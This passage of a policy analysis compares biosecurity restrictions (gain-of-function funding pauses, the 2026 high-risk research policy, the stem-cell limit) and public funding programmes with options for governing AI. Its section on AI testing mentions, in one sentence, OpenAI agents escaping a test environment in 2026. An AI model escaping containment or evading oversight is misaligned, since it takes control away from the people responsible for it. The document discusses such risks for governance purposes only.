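The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports oversight but calls the difference between prohibited and potentially dangerous research "ambiguous as written". It argues that broad definitions combined with high penalties will inhibit work on infectious disease. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect and treat illness. The society's members depend on the grants in question, so its objection is unsurprising, but the policy's text supports its claim that the boundary is ambiguous.

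Lipsitch's criticism is harder to dismiss because he has spent years asking for tighter rules. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials could implement the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive". He viewed the 2024 version more favourably, and he objects more to the new policy's uncertainty than to its strictness. A cautious university lawyer and an ambitious laboratory head could read the same sentence of the policy and reach opposite conclusions.

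Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, suspects that the policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease. In the full article, which the Chinese news site Huxiu carries in translation as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), she objects more fundamentally that researchers can't always predict the result of an experiment, which is why they do it. The mousepox study supports her, but the H7N9 study shows that researchers sometimes can, because its aim was to learn how the virus might become airborne.

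The government defends the policy as simpler than what it replaced. ASPR's introduction to the policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), calls it "a single, clear standard" in place of several complex and subjective ones. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, arguing that some categories of research are too risky to pursue and that researchers, institutions and funders must all be accountable for identifying them. He also likes that funding agencies will no longer oversee themselves.

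The independent board improves on a system in which the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether anyone else would examine it. A flat ban would also spare officials from weighing uncertain benefits each time, but bans work best on acts that everyone can identify. Mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, come close to meeting that standard, because a footnote in the policy names them and no biologist would make one by accident. Most of the seven outcomes are much harder to identify. Agencies could still supply the missing examples in their guidance, and the board could publish reasons for its decisions that researchers learn from, so how well the policy works depends heavily on documents and people that were not yet in place.

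### What carries over to AI

If a government required AI developers to report any model they reasonably anticipated would help someone make a weapon, developers would face the same difficulty as NIH's programme officers, and could choose whichever threshold of likelihood suited them. A rule for AI would need to state that threshold. Signed attestations, random audits and a reviewer independent of the funder would also be useful for AI projects with a definite aim, such as a program that writes exploits.

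Reviewers have less information to work with when they assess a general-purpose model before it is built. The H7N9 researchers named the virus and the property that interested them in their title, but the developer of a model with many uses has no comparable plan to show.

AI officials can replace much of their forecasting with measurement, because a developer can run thousands of tests on a finished model before giving the public access. Biosecurity officials cannot do the same, because making a virus to find out whether it is dangerous may create the danger. Testing AI models also carries some risk, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in 2026. The nearest biological equivalent is the growth limit that NIH imposed on EcoHealth. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to stop and seek review once a model reached a certain score. It would want to run some of the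 tests itself, because relying on reports served NIH poorly.

These penalties would work poorly on AI companies. Universities obey the 2026 policy because they can't easily do without federal grants. The leading AI companies train their models with private money, so they are in the same position as the privately funded laboratories that HHS could not see. To have the same power over these companies, a government would need a licensing law or some other leverage, such as its own purchases.

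The 2026 policy exempts purely computational research, even if it uses software to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The policy applies once somebody proposes to make or alter an agent based on such a design. Meanwhile, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy must convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology.

Exempting computational work makes some sense, because turning a design into a living virus takes a laboratory, materials and skill, which gives officials a later step at which to intervene. A broader rule might also have covered the software that researchers use to design vaccines. The case for the exemption is weaker for people who would never apply for a federal grant, because they could use a published design without passing any of these checks. A similar exemption would make even less sense for software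 attacks, because an exploit needs no laboratory and officials would have nothing left to review.

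## Do pauses slow the work they target?

American officials have sometimes stopped funding a whole category of pathogen experiments until they could decide which ones were too dangerous. Scientists may continue the research during a funding pause if they find other money. Gain-of-function research has gone through three pauses since 2012. Scientists agreed on the first among themselves, and the White House ordered the other two.

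| | Halt of 2012–2013 | Pause of 2014–2017 | Suspension begun in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Gain-of-function work on H5N1 bird flu | Work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | Work on any infectious agent or toxin that seeks one of seven outcomes |
| Authority | The researchers' own agreement | The White House, over all federal funding | An executive order, over all federal funding |
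| Length | About a year | 38 months, against a planned 12 | Over 17 months by December 2026 |
| Exceptions | None needed, since nothing bound the researchers | For urgent work; 10 of 21 projects got one | None |
| Result | New bird flu proposals passed review in 2013 | 11 projects got no exception | NIH suspended over 40 awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis |

### What the first two pauses stopped

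The first pause followed experiments in 2011 that enabled H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that the researchers insisted they had worked safely. Scientists in the field nevertheless stopped voluntarily, for about a year according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. The halt seems to have postponed experiments more than it discouraged them. In 2013, two proposals on how bird flu spreads among mammals passed peer review at NIH, which funded both.

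The White House ordered the second pause in October 2014, after a series of safety failures in federal laboratories. Officials had found undeclared pathogens in insecure laboratories, and unprotected workers who might have been infected. The pause covered influenza, SARS and MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome, another coronavirus disease).

HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) explained that contractors had to stop the covered work, while researchers who already held grants could choose whether to. Those researchers could spend the money they had, but they had a strong incentive to stop because NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) ruled out new or continuation funding for the covered work. Surveillance, computer modelling and work on isolated genes could continue. NIH still accepted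 and scored proposals for covered research as usual, and its staff looked for ways to redirect the researchers to other experiments.

The pause affected few projects. NIAID, which had issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 fiscal year, first wrote to at least 14 institutions about 18 grants or contracts. Francis Collins, NIH's director at the time, told reporters that the count had risen to 21 by the end of the pause. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* (2017), which summarises those interviews, adds that 10 of the 21 received exceptions. Collins thought the other 11 studies were "probably obsolete", and that researchers who wanted to resume would probably have to apply again.

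An exception required the head of the funding agency to find that the work was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Nearly half of the projects that the pause caught got one. Either the pause covered too much urgently useful work, or agency heads applied the test loosely and let through work the pause was meant to stop. Collins's figures don't show which. The 11 studies that got no exception show that a long pause can end a project, not just delay it, because the question may no longer be interesting by the time the pause ends.

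For the two bird flu projects funded after 2013, NIH let the laboratories spend the money on other research under the same awards. The scientists kept their grants, which probably made the pause easier to accept. The pause also lasted longer for them than for anyone who received an exception. It ended generally in December 2017, but these two projects had to wait for the P3CO review and did not get money for the paused work until 2019. According to ASPR, NIH's support for one of them ended in August 2020, so the approved work on that project had federal money for at most 20 months.

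The pause applied to every federal agency, which made it harder to move the work to another funder. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the health department had funded all the disputed projects, so a pause covering only that department would have left the impression that another could take them over. Private and foreign funding was still available. Shea warned at the outset that the work might move to countries with fewer restrictions, or that researchers might leave the field.

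### Whether the pause covered the Wuhan experiments

In 2016 NIH staff had to decide whether the pause applied to coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which NIH was funding through EcoHealth Alliance. Their emails became public after a lawsuit by a campaign group critical of the decision, and U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* quotes them at length.

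EcoHealth's Chinese partners had inserted genes from newly discovered bat viruses into another bat virus, WIV-1, which is related to the SARS virus. EcoHealth proposed to test the resulting chimeras in mice that carried human genes, and to build more chimeras from the MERS virus. The pause applied if officials could reasonably expect the work to make "influenza, MERS, or SARS viruses" more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

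Peter Daszak, who ran EcoHealth, argued that the pause did not apply because WIV-1 resembled SARS but was a different virus, and nobody had shown that it infected people. In an earlier experiment, the SARS virus had become less infectious when researchers gave it the WIV-1 spike, the protein that lets a coronavirus enter cells. He argued that the new MERS chimeras would be too distant from the known deadly strain to be likely to cause disease. He also promised to stop if a chimera proved more harmful.

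A senior NIAID official agreed that the SARS-like work was "technically not covered by the pause". She saw more potential for gain of function in the MERS experiments but thought Daszak had the right safeguards. Several colleagues agreed, and on 7 July NIH told EcoHealth that it could go ahead. Daszak and Anthony Fauci, who led NIAID at the time, later testified to Congress that the experiments had not met the definition.

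Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a leading critic of gain-of-function research, calls the official's reading a "deliberate misrepresentation". Critics can point to warnings available in 2016. A paper published three months before Daszak's letter concluded that viruses like WIV-1 could infect people directly. Daszak had also told *Nature* that research on another bat virus made that virus "a clear and present danger", and one of the chimeras carried its spike gene. In the mouse experiments, one chimera was later found to be far more infectious than WIV-1 and at times exceeded NIH's growth limit.

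The wording of the pause does not settle whether it covered the experiments. NIH's notice did not define "SARS viruses", which could mean only the virus behind the outbreak that began in 2002 or its relatives as well, and it did not specify what officials should compare a chimera with. The chimera tested in mice outdid its parent virus, but that does not prove it was worse than SARS. The result also came too late to show what officials should have expected. The MERS experiments are harder to place outside the pause, because the notice named MERS and the official saw potential for gain of function in them.

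HHS had left unclear cases to the funding agency, so NIH was entitled to decide. But its staff relied heavily on assurances from the applicant, who did not mention in the letter that the recent paper had found a danger to people. Relying on those assurances so heavily was poor practice, even if the staff's conclusion was right. None of these experiments produced the virus that causes COVID-19, which is genetically too different from the viruses studied, and nobody has proved whether that virus came from a laboratory or from nature.

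### The suspension that began in 2025

The third pause came with President Trump's executive order of May 2025. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 18 June, suspended existing awards that met the order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research and ruled out exceptions. Researchers had 12 days to review their projects, including unfunded collaborations, and report any that NIH had missed.

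By late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), an American organisation that campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 that concerned tuberculosis. In a letter to the White House that *Science* obtained, NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

Twelve of the tuberculosis awards fell under the part of the definition about making a microbe resist treatment or evade detection. Most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium survive antibiotics or escape the immune system, and some were meant to weaken it. ASM (2025), writing for 40 organisations, complained that NIH had halted experiments that tuberculosis researchers had conducted safely for more than 40 years. Some of these organisations represent scientists who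 depend on such grants, but their complaint about scope can be checked against the definition, which covers a researcher who breeds resistant bacteria to study resistance, even if patients already carry equally resistant strains.

NIH blamed its own staff for the confusion. According to its statement, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the director's office asked NIAID for every project that could meet the definition. NIAID staff drew up the list but then "inappropriately" decided which projects qualified and shortened it. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, with final decisions to follow under the new policy.

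According to Treatment Action Group, the *Washington Post* reported that Memoli overrode agency experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that they had judged safe. The two versions describe much the same events but differ over whether the staff were exercising expertise or exceeding their instructions. NIH defended the pause as only temporary, but that defence has weakened because NIH kept the flagged research on hold after the new policy appeared in July 2026.

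Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reports that people who had wanted a crackdown had the opposite complaint, that the 40 or so suspensions included almost no virology. Ebright, who had praised the order as a "major step", counted dozens of continuing projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses that he thought met the definition. He accused the officials in charge of virology grants of having "simply nullified the executive order" by not reporting these projects.

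The list includes strikingly few virology projects, but it does not show why. Officials may have defied the order, or honestly judged that the missing projects fell outside it. Some critics distrust NIAID's acting director, Jeffery Taubenberger, because he has long supported such research. He said well-informed people could disagree wherever one drew the line. NIH denied a separate news report that it planned to keep funding the creation of new pandemic viruses, and said it strongly supported the order.

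The same order could cover harmless projects and miss dangerous ones because somebody first had to list a project, and somebody then had to decide whether it was dangerous. The definition covered only work that could have significant consequences for society, which might have spared much of the tuberculosis research. But applying that condition takes judgement, and Memoli had told the staff to submit everything. A virology project that nobody listed never reached him. Suppose one office lists all 30 of its possible cases and another lists none of its 30. Broadening the definition would then bring in more harmless projects from the first office and still none from the second.

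Complete lists would not have solved the problem either. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mapped about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022 in which scientists had added abilities to pathogens or removed abilities from them. They often did both in the same study, with the same procedures. A pause on strengthening pathogens will therefore also stop some work that weakens them. About a quarter of the papers concerned vaccine development.

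Nobody appears to have published a study that uses counts of papers or citations to examine any of the three pauses. Such a study would be difficult because the 2014 pause applied to only 21 projects, almost half of which were released from it, and papers appear long after the experiments. By the time of the third pause, suspicions about the origin of COVID-19 had also dried up funding for scientists who collect or alter dangerous pathogens, according to The New York Times' *Lab Leak Fight Casts Chill Over Virology Research*. A later fall in publications might reflect those suspicions as much as any formal rule.

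### The stem-cell limit of 2001

Economists have measured the effects of a similar restriction on stem-cell research. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem-cell lines that already existed, but not for making or studying new ones. A line is a population of cells that keeps multiplying in the laboratory, so many scientists can use it. Scientists with private or state money could work on any line, but if they also had federal money, they had to keep their work on new lines in a separate laboratory from their federally funded work.

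In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern estimated how much American research would have appeared without this policy. They compared stem cell research with RNA interference, a way of switching genes off, which was a similar field that the policy didn't affect. Both fields had breakthroughs in 1998 and began largely in the United States, and scientists could not easily move between them. The economists took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, then counted how many later papers by American and by foreign scientists cited them each year.

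To illustrate the comparison, suppose that Americans and foreigners at first publish equal numbers of citing papers in both fields. A few years later, Americans publish 40 for every 100 foreign papers on stem cells, and 80 for every 100 on RNA interference. The fall to 80 reflects the general growth of science abroad. Dividing 40 by 80 gives 0.5, so American stem-cell research is at half the level it would otherwise have reached. The actual model also adjusts for the age of each founding paper and for how often scientists cite it in general.

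By this measure, American output was 59% lower in 2002 and 2003 than it would have been, and 29% lower from 2004 to 2007. The lowest point came in 2003, and by 2007 the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

The recovery was uneven, and the rule about federal money shifted the work towards rich universities and scientists with foreign partners. The top 25 American universities nearly caught up after 2003, while other institutions remained behind. Harvard opened a stem-cell institute in 2004, and by 2006 donors had given it about $50 million. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards. State money helped little at first, because no state awarded research grants until New Jersey did in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

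The policy may not explain the whole slump. American output had already fallen by 51% in 2001, too early for a decision made that August to have had much effect on published papers. Furman and colleagues attribute that fall to uncertainty after the presidential election, when the new administration froze stem-cell proposals. The decline is also relative to what scientists had come to expect, because the policy provided the first federal grants for this research. Another comparison, with other kinds of stem-cell research, shows a significant drop only in 2002 and 2003. The economists trust this comparison less because scientists shut out of one kind of research could move to another.

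In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and found no significant overall effect. Americans accounted for 34% of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because only 42 of the papers appeared in the first five years and the slump therefore barely affects the total. Vakili and colleagues also saw an early lag, though they credit state funding with more of the recovery.

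American work on deriving new stem-cell lines, which the policy was meant to discourage, fell by about 6% relative to the country's other embryonic stem-cell research. Scientists in countries with looser rules increased their share of this work. Some researchers in China, India and Brazil saw American reluctance as a chance to compete.

Laws against the research itself were associated with a larger difference. Scientists in ten countries where law or strong cultural norms constrained the research, including Germany and Japan, produced 11% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells but 25% of those on RNA interference. This is only a correlation, and the norms may have mattered more than the laws. But a larger difference would make sense, because a scientist can replace a missing grant but cannot easily get around a national ban without a foreign laboratory.

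Furman and colleagues expected scientists to resist a funding restriction most when a field is exciting, when other money is available and when they reject the reason for the rule. Gain-of-function research on influenza probably has fewer rich donors than stem cell research did, so a federal pause may slow it more. AI has far more private money than either field. A pause in government grants would barely affect the leading AI companies, and university researchers might move to industry to continue the work.

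### When bans succeed

Sandberg reviews past attempts to restrict technology and finds that bans can work under three conditions. The first is that the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or that its use is obvious. Governments failed to keep the principles of nuclear weapons secret, but could still restrict the materials and key components. Training the most advanced AI models currently meets this condition because it takes so many chips. Adapting a model that is already public does not, and the practice can spread as easily as encryption software did. Some uses of AI are also more obvious than others. A regulator can see a company selling a hiring tool, but a criminal who uses a model to find software flaws has good reason to hide it.

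Bans also work when few people want the technology. Governments agreed in 1977 not to use weather modification as a weapon, and military interest has stayed low, partly because the methods tried in Vietnam were unreliable. Demand for general-purpose AI is high, but it may be low for some uses, such as designing new pathogens, for which few legitimate customers would pay. A ban on that use would meet little commercial opposition. However, the few people who wanted to design pathogens would be the least likely to obey, and they might be able to do it with a model that companies had built for other purposes.

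The remaining condition is a single point of decision and enforcement. The 2014 pause met it within the federal government because one order covered every agency. Governments can sometimes meet it by acting through the right intermediary. A 2006 American law barred banks and card companies from processing payments for online gambling, without outlawing the gambling itself. Some gamblers found ways around it, but the industry aimed at Americans did not grow. Cloud companies could similarly refuse to run forbidden AI training for their customers. They would have no control over a developer with its own data centre, or over an open-weight model on somebody's own computer.

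Sandberg found no ban that was completely effective, but a restriction can have effects that outlast it. Since the 1950s the US government has been able to order inventors to keep patents secret if publication would harm national security. These orders appear to have reduced later invention and commercial use even after officials lifted them. A ban on AI research into software attacks could have a similarly lasting effect on universities and established companies, including those whose published exploits help defenders fix software flaws.

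## Does targeted public money change what gets built?

A grant is easier to introduce than a ban, but it can still fail if scientists don't want to change topic, or if they go back to their old one when the money runs out. Forethought worries that subsidies may pay for things companies were about to build anyway, and that they may speed up AI in general. Those concerns need testing too.

### The price of a new research topic

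Scientists can ask NIH for money to study a health question they choose. NIH also issues requests for applications, which set aside money for research on topics its staff have picked. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these requests to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on.

Software scored how similar the wording of each call was to each scientist's earlier papers, giving extra weight to rare topics that appeared in both. Myers then looked at who applied. In his model, scientists weigh the money they can expect against what they would give up to move to the new topic, and they consider how many rivals will apply. Moving can be expensive, since a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, and years of specialised knowledge may be worth much less in another field.

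Getting scientists to change topics even slightly was expensive. Suppose a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be an easy next project. Testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be a slightly bigger change, about average for NIH applicants. Myers estimates that the virologist would want roughly four times as much expected grant money before preferring the bigger change.

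Expected money is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a scientist with a one-in-five chance of $400,000 a year can expect $80,000. NIH could quadruple that by doubling both the grant and the chance of winning. A draft of the study put the necessary increase at $1 million a year, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) found that researchers' decisions to apply for funding depended far more on how similar a call was to their past work than on money. Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A call therefore mostly attracts people who already work close to its topic. NIH had an easier task during the 2014 funding pause because the two bird flu laboratories it redirected already held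 awards.

Myers found that targeted calls for research proposals attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for their extra cost. Their long-term effect is more doubtful. The American Council on Science and Health, summarising an early draft of the study, reported that many recipients returned to their main interests once the grant ended.

The estimate is less certain because NIH does not choose its topics at random. Staff told Myers that they use calls to fill gaps in the research they fund, so the topics may appeal to scientists less than average. But members of Congress also ask for work on particular diseases, often where lobbying is strong and the science is promising. These two influences could bias the estimate in opposite directions.

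The study also covers only biomedical scientists. An AI researcher who switches from finding software flaws to repairing them needs no new laboratory, so a similar move may cost less. But that researcher can probably earn far more in industry than a virologist can. A funding call for automatic repair would mostly attract people who already know how to find and exploit flaws, since their work is closest to the topic.

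### Changing prices instead of giving grants

Changes in prices, subsidies or rules can also shift innovation, which economists call directed technical change. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues looked for it in the car industry in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016). They classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on internal combustion engines as dirty. They counted only inventions patented in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan, to leave out trivial ones.

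Car firms sell in different countries, so a change in one country's fuel tax affects some firms more than others. The economists inferred each firm's markets from where it had sought patents before 1986, and used this to calculate an average fuel price for each firm. If a firm had filed 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American fuel prices made up two thirds of its average and German ones a third, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. The economists then examined how patenting by 3,412 firms changed between 1986 and 2005 as these averages changed. Oil costs much the same everywhere, so most of the differences in fuel prices between countries came from taxes.

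A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. In an average year, 1,000 of these firms produced about 81 clean patents and 227 dirty ones, so that means roughly eight more clean patents and 13 fewer dirty ones. Higher electricity prices were associated with fewer clean patents. This makes it less likely that firms were simply reacting to public concern about the climate, which would probably have raised both fuel and electricity prices.

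Firms also tended to keep inventing the kind of technology they had patented before. A firm with 10% more existing clean patents went on to produce about 3% more new ones, and for dirty patents the figure was nearly 6%. Firms also tended to invent the same kind of technology as other inventors in the countries where their own inventors worked. A successful early push toward clean technology may therefore continue to have an effect after it ends, while a late one has to overcome more accumulated experience with dirty technology.

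Government research subsidies for energy-efficient transport had no detectable effect on clean patents, which cover technologies that could replace the petrol engine. Aghion and colleagues also looked separately at "grey" patents, which cover ways to make combustion engines more efficient, and found that a 10% larger subsidy was associated with about 0.8% more of them. Most of the subsidies had been for efficiency, so they seem to have slightly increased the kind of innovation they funded.

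The price results are less solid when the economists use fuel taxes alone. A 10% higher tax is associated with 4% more clean patents in their preferred model, but the effect is not statistically significant with two other methods. Patents are also only a rough guide to which cars people end up driving.

A fuel tax would be hard to copy for AI. It favours electric cars because they don't burn petrol, but protective and dangerous AI use the same chips and electricity, so a tax on computing power would make both more expensive. Liability for harm is a closer equivalent because it raises the cost of a dangerous product more than that of a safe one, at least when courts can trace the harm to the developer.

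### Buying vaccines and buying readiness

Two American programmes for medical emergencies show how much the effect of public money depends on what it pays for. Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020, backed six COVID-19 vaccine candidates of three different types at once, so that one failure would not hold up the rest. Officials ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew which vaccines worked, and they paid for production to start while trials were still running. Pfizer accepted no American money for development, but it had a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses if its vaccine was authorised. American regulators authorised Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines in December 2020, but they never authorised two of the six candidates.

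Officials also had good science to build on. After earlier coronavirus outbreaks, researchers at NIH and elsewhere had learned how to hold the spike protein in the shape a vaccine needs, and others had spent many years developing the mRNA method that Pfizer and Moderna used. Warp Speed shortened the last stage of that work, and the same money could not have bought the same vaccines twenty years earlier.

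In 2012, HHS had set up three manufacturing centres to produce vaccines and drugs quickly in a pandemic. GAO reported in 2023 that the centres had not met this goal. Until COVID-19 arrived, HHS paid them to make small batches for other manufacturers. It then paid to reserve their capacity for large-scale production, but they struggled with quality control. One site eventually shut down because of cross-contamination that had spoiled doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, one of the six Warp Speed was backing.

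In its own review, HHS blamed a lack of regular work. The department had no dedicated money for orders in quiet years, and outside manufacturers had little interest in using the centres. Staff need practice making vaccines in huge quantities to do it reliably. The centres had a general duty to be ready, whereas Warp Speed's contractors had a definite product, a deadline and a guaranteed buyer.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because Warp Speed operated during an emergency, when Congress was willing to spend very large sums on a vaccine, while the centres operated mostly in years when few people were worried. But protective technology usually has to be maintained through such years. HHS's replacement for the centres also had no sustainable source of funding when GAO examined it. By May 2026 HHS had adopted the risk-management methods that GAO recommended, which should help officials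 notice a shortage of orders but don't generate new ones.

A government that bought an AI system for repairing software and kept it in reserve for a national emergency could expect similar trouble. Hospitals that used the system every week would find its faults earlier.

### What four AI programmes have bought

The AI Cyber Challenge comes closest to Warp Speed's conditional purchases. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran it with a federal health research agency to produce systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The challenge paid mainly for results. It offered $29.5 million in prizes, scored entries with a public formula and required finalists to release their systems (DARPA, 2024). Cybersecurity Dive reported that 42 teams took part in the 2024 semifinal and seven went on to the final.

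In the August 2025 final, the systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted 70 flaws. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, they found 54 of the flaws and repaired 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per repair. Each successful task cost about $152 in computing. In the semifinal, the entrants found only 22 planted flaws and repaired 15, although the code and flaws were different.

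The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They repaired 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs, according to CyberScoop. This is a serious gap, because operating systems and much other basic software are written largely in C. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) nevertheless announced that the contestants had shown that AI could secure the open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. That conclusion was generous, since most of the flaws in the contest were planted.

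Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave the contestants more than $1 million in credits for their models, according to Axios, so DARPA did not have to pay for them. The teams combined these general-purpose models with older methods of analysing software. Part of the improvement between the two rounds probably came from better models, which companies would have released anyway. But DARPA got working repair tools released publicly eight months before Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos. The benefit depends on how many software maintainers adopted the tools.

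The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds alignment research, a field with few customers. The institute announced £15 million for the project in 2025, and the fund had reached £27 million by February 2026 as other donors joined. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that, according to the British government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first 60 grants went to projects in eight countries and averaged £450,000 each, with a cap of £1 million per grant.

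The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out two problems, and applicants must address one of them. They can work on preventing an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries, or on designing systems that do not try to. A research funder can use this distinction because applicants can explain how their work bears on either problem. The institute planned a second round for summer 2026. By December, researchers in the first round had held their grants for less than ten months, which is too short to judge what the money achieved.

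The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research, began its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. The programme focuses on formal verification, or proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under such guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to accept a "gatekeeper" that would check powerful AI before anyone used it.

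In November 2025 ARIA abandoned a competition to choose a team to develop the specialised AI this plan needed. David Dalrymple, the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon gain many of the abilities he wanted without ARIA's help. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. ARIA moved the competition's £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to tools that help people and AI systems write and check proofs.

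ARIA also gave up on a quick international agreement about gatekeepers. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in May 2026 that one had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* names cybersecurity as the initial focus. ARIA had first planned to hold back unverified AI but ended up funding defences, much as Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

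The tools strand was fully funded by then, but some money was still available for applications. A call that closed in July offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building verified defences, and £2 million to £3 million to a team that would attack them, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites further proposals but warns that some reviews may end without any awards. The programme finishes at the end of 2027.

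The American government's Genesis Mission is much larger and has a broader purpose. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. Its goal is that, within ten years, each dollar the country invests in science and engineering should achieve twice as much (insideHPC, *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science*, 2025). After first awarding $320 million, the Department of Energy offered $293 million for teams to apply AI to more than 20 national challenges (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026).

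In July the Department of Energy chose 278 projects on scientific merit. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) says that selection only opens negotiations and does not commit the department to pay. Winners also get access to the national laboratories' computers and to models from companies. This is one version of what *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* proposed in 2024, that governments allocate computing power.

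The total is uncertain because the department did not give one, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*. Skinner (2026), writing for the American innovation-policy organisation SSTI, reported that the projects would share up to $5 billion, about 17 times the amount in the March call. Companies and other partners promised more than $800 million on top, partly in computing credits and access to models, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

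New public money can also replace existing public funding. Deborah Ross, a Democratic member of Congress quoted by AIP, welcomed the mission but objected that the administration had proposed a 7% cut to the department's Office of Science and terminated billions of dollars in grants. If a physicist loses an ordinary grant and wins a Genesis award, the government has changed the physicist's methods without adding to the country's research.

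### Public sums beside private ones

These programmes are tiny compared with what companies spend on computing power for general-purpose AI. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Together that is up to $740 billion. The table divides this total by the size of each programme, converting pounds at about $1.34.

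| Programme | Sum | Companies' planned spending per programme dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge (prizes) | $29.5 million | About $25,000 |
| Alignment Project (first round) | £27 million ($36 million) | About $20,000 |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million ($79 million) | About $9,400 |
| Genesis Mission (December awards and March call) | $613 million | About $1,200 |
| All four | About $758 million | About $980 |

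At their planned rate, the four companies would take less than two hours to spend as much as the first three programmes' combined budget. If Skinner's $5 billion figure is right, the ratio of the companies' planned spending to the budget of all four programmes falls from nearly 1,000 to about 135.

The ratio exaggerates the difference in some ways. Capital spending pays for buildings and chips, many of which serve ordinary cloud customers, while most of the public money pays for research. But the programmes run for several years, so their yearly budgets are even smaller, and no government could use sums like these to change the industry's overall direction. It is more useful to compare the public money with other spending on the same problem.

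Small sums can matter a great deal in a field with few funders. The Alignment Project began with £15 million, or about $20 million, a small amount next to the cost of a data centre. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of alignment research, had given to technical work on alignment and oversight in the previous year.

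The market also does little to fund repairs to open-source software. Thousands of companies and hospitals may depend on a program that volunteers maintain, but, as with pandemic detection, no single user has much reason to pay. At the contest's price of $152 for each successful task, $1 million would cover about 6,500 tasks. People would still have to review and install the repairs, which would probably cost more than the computing.

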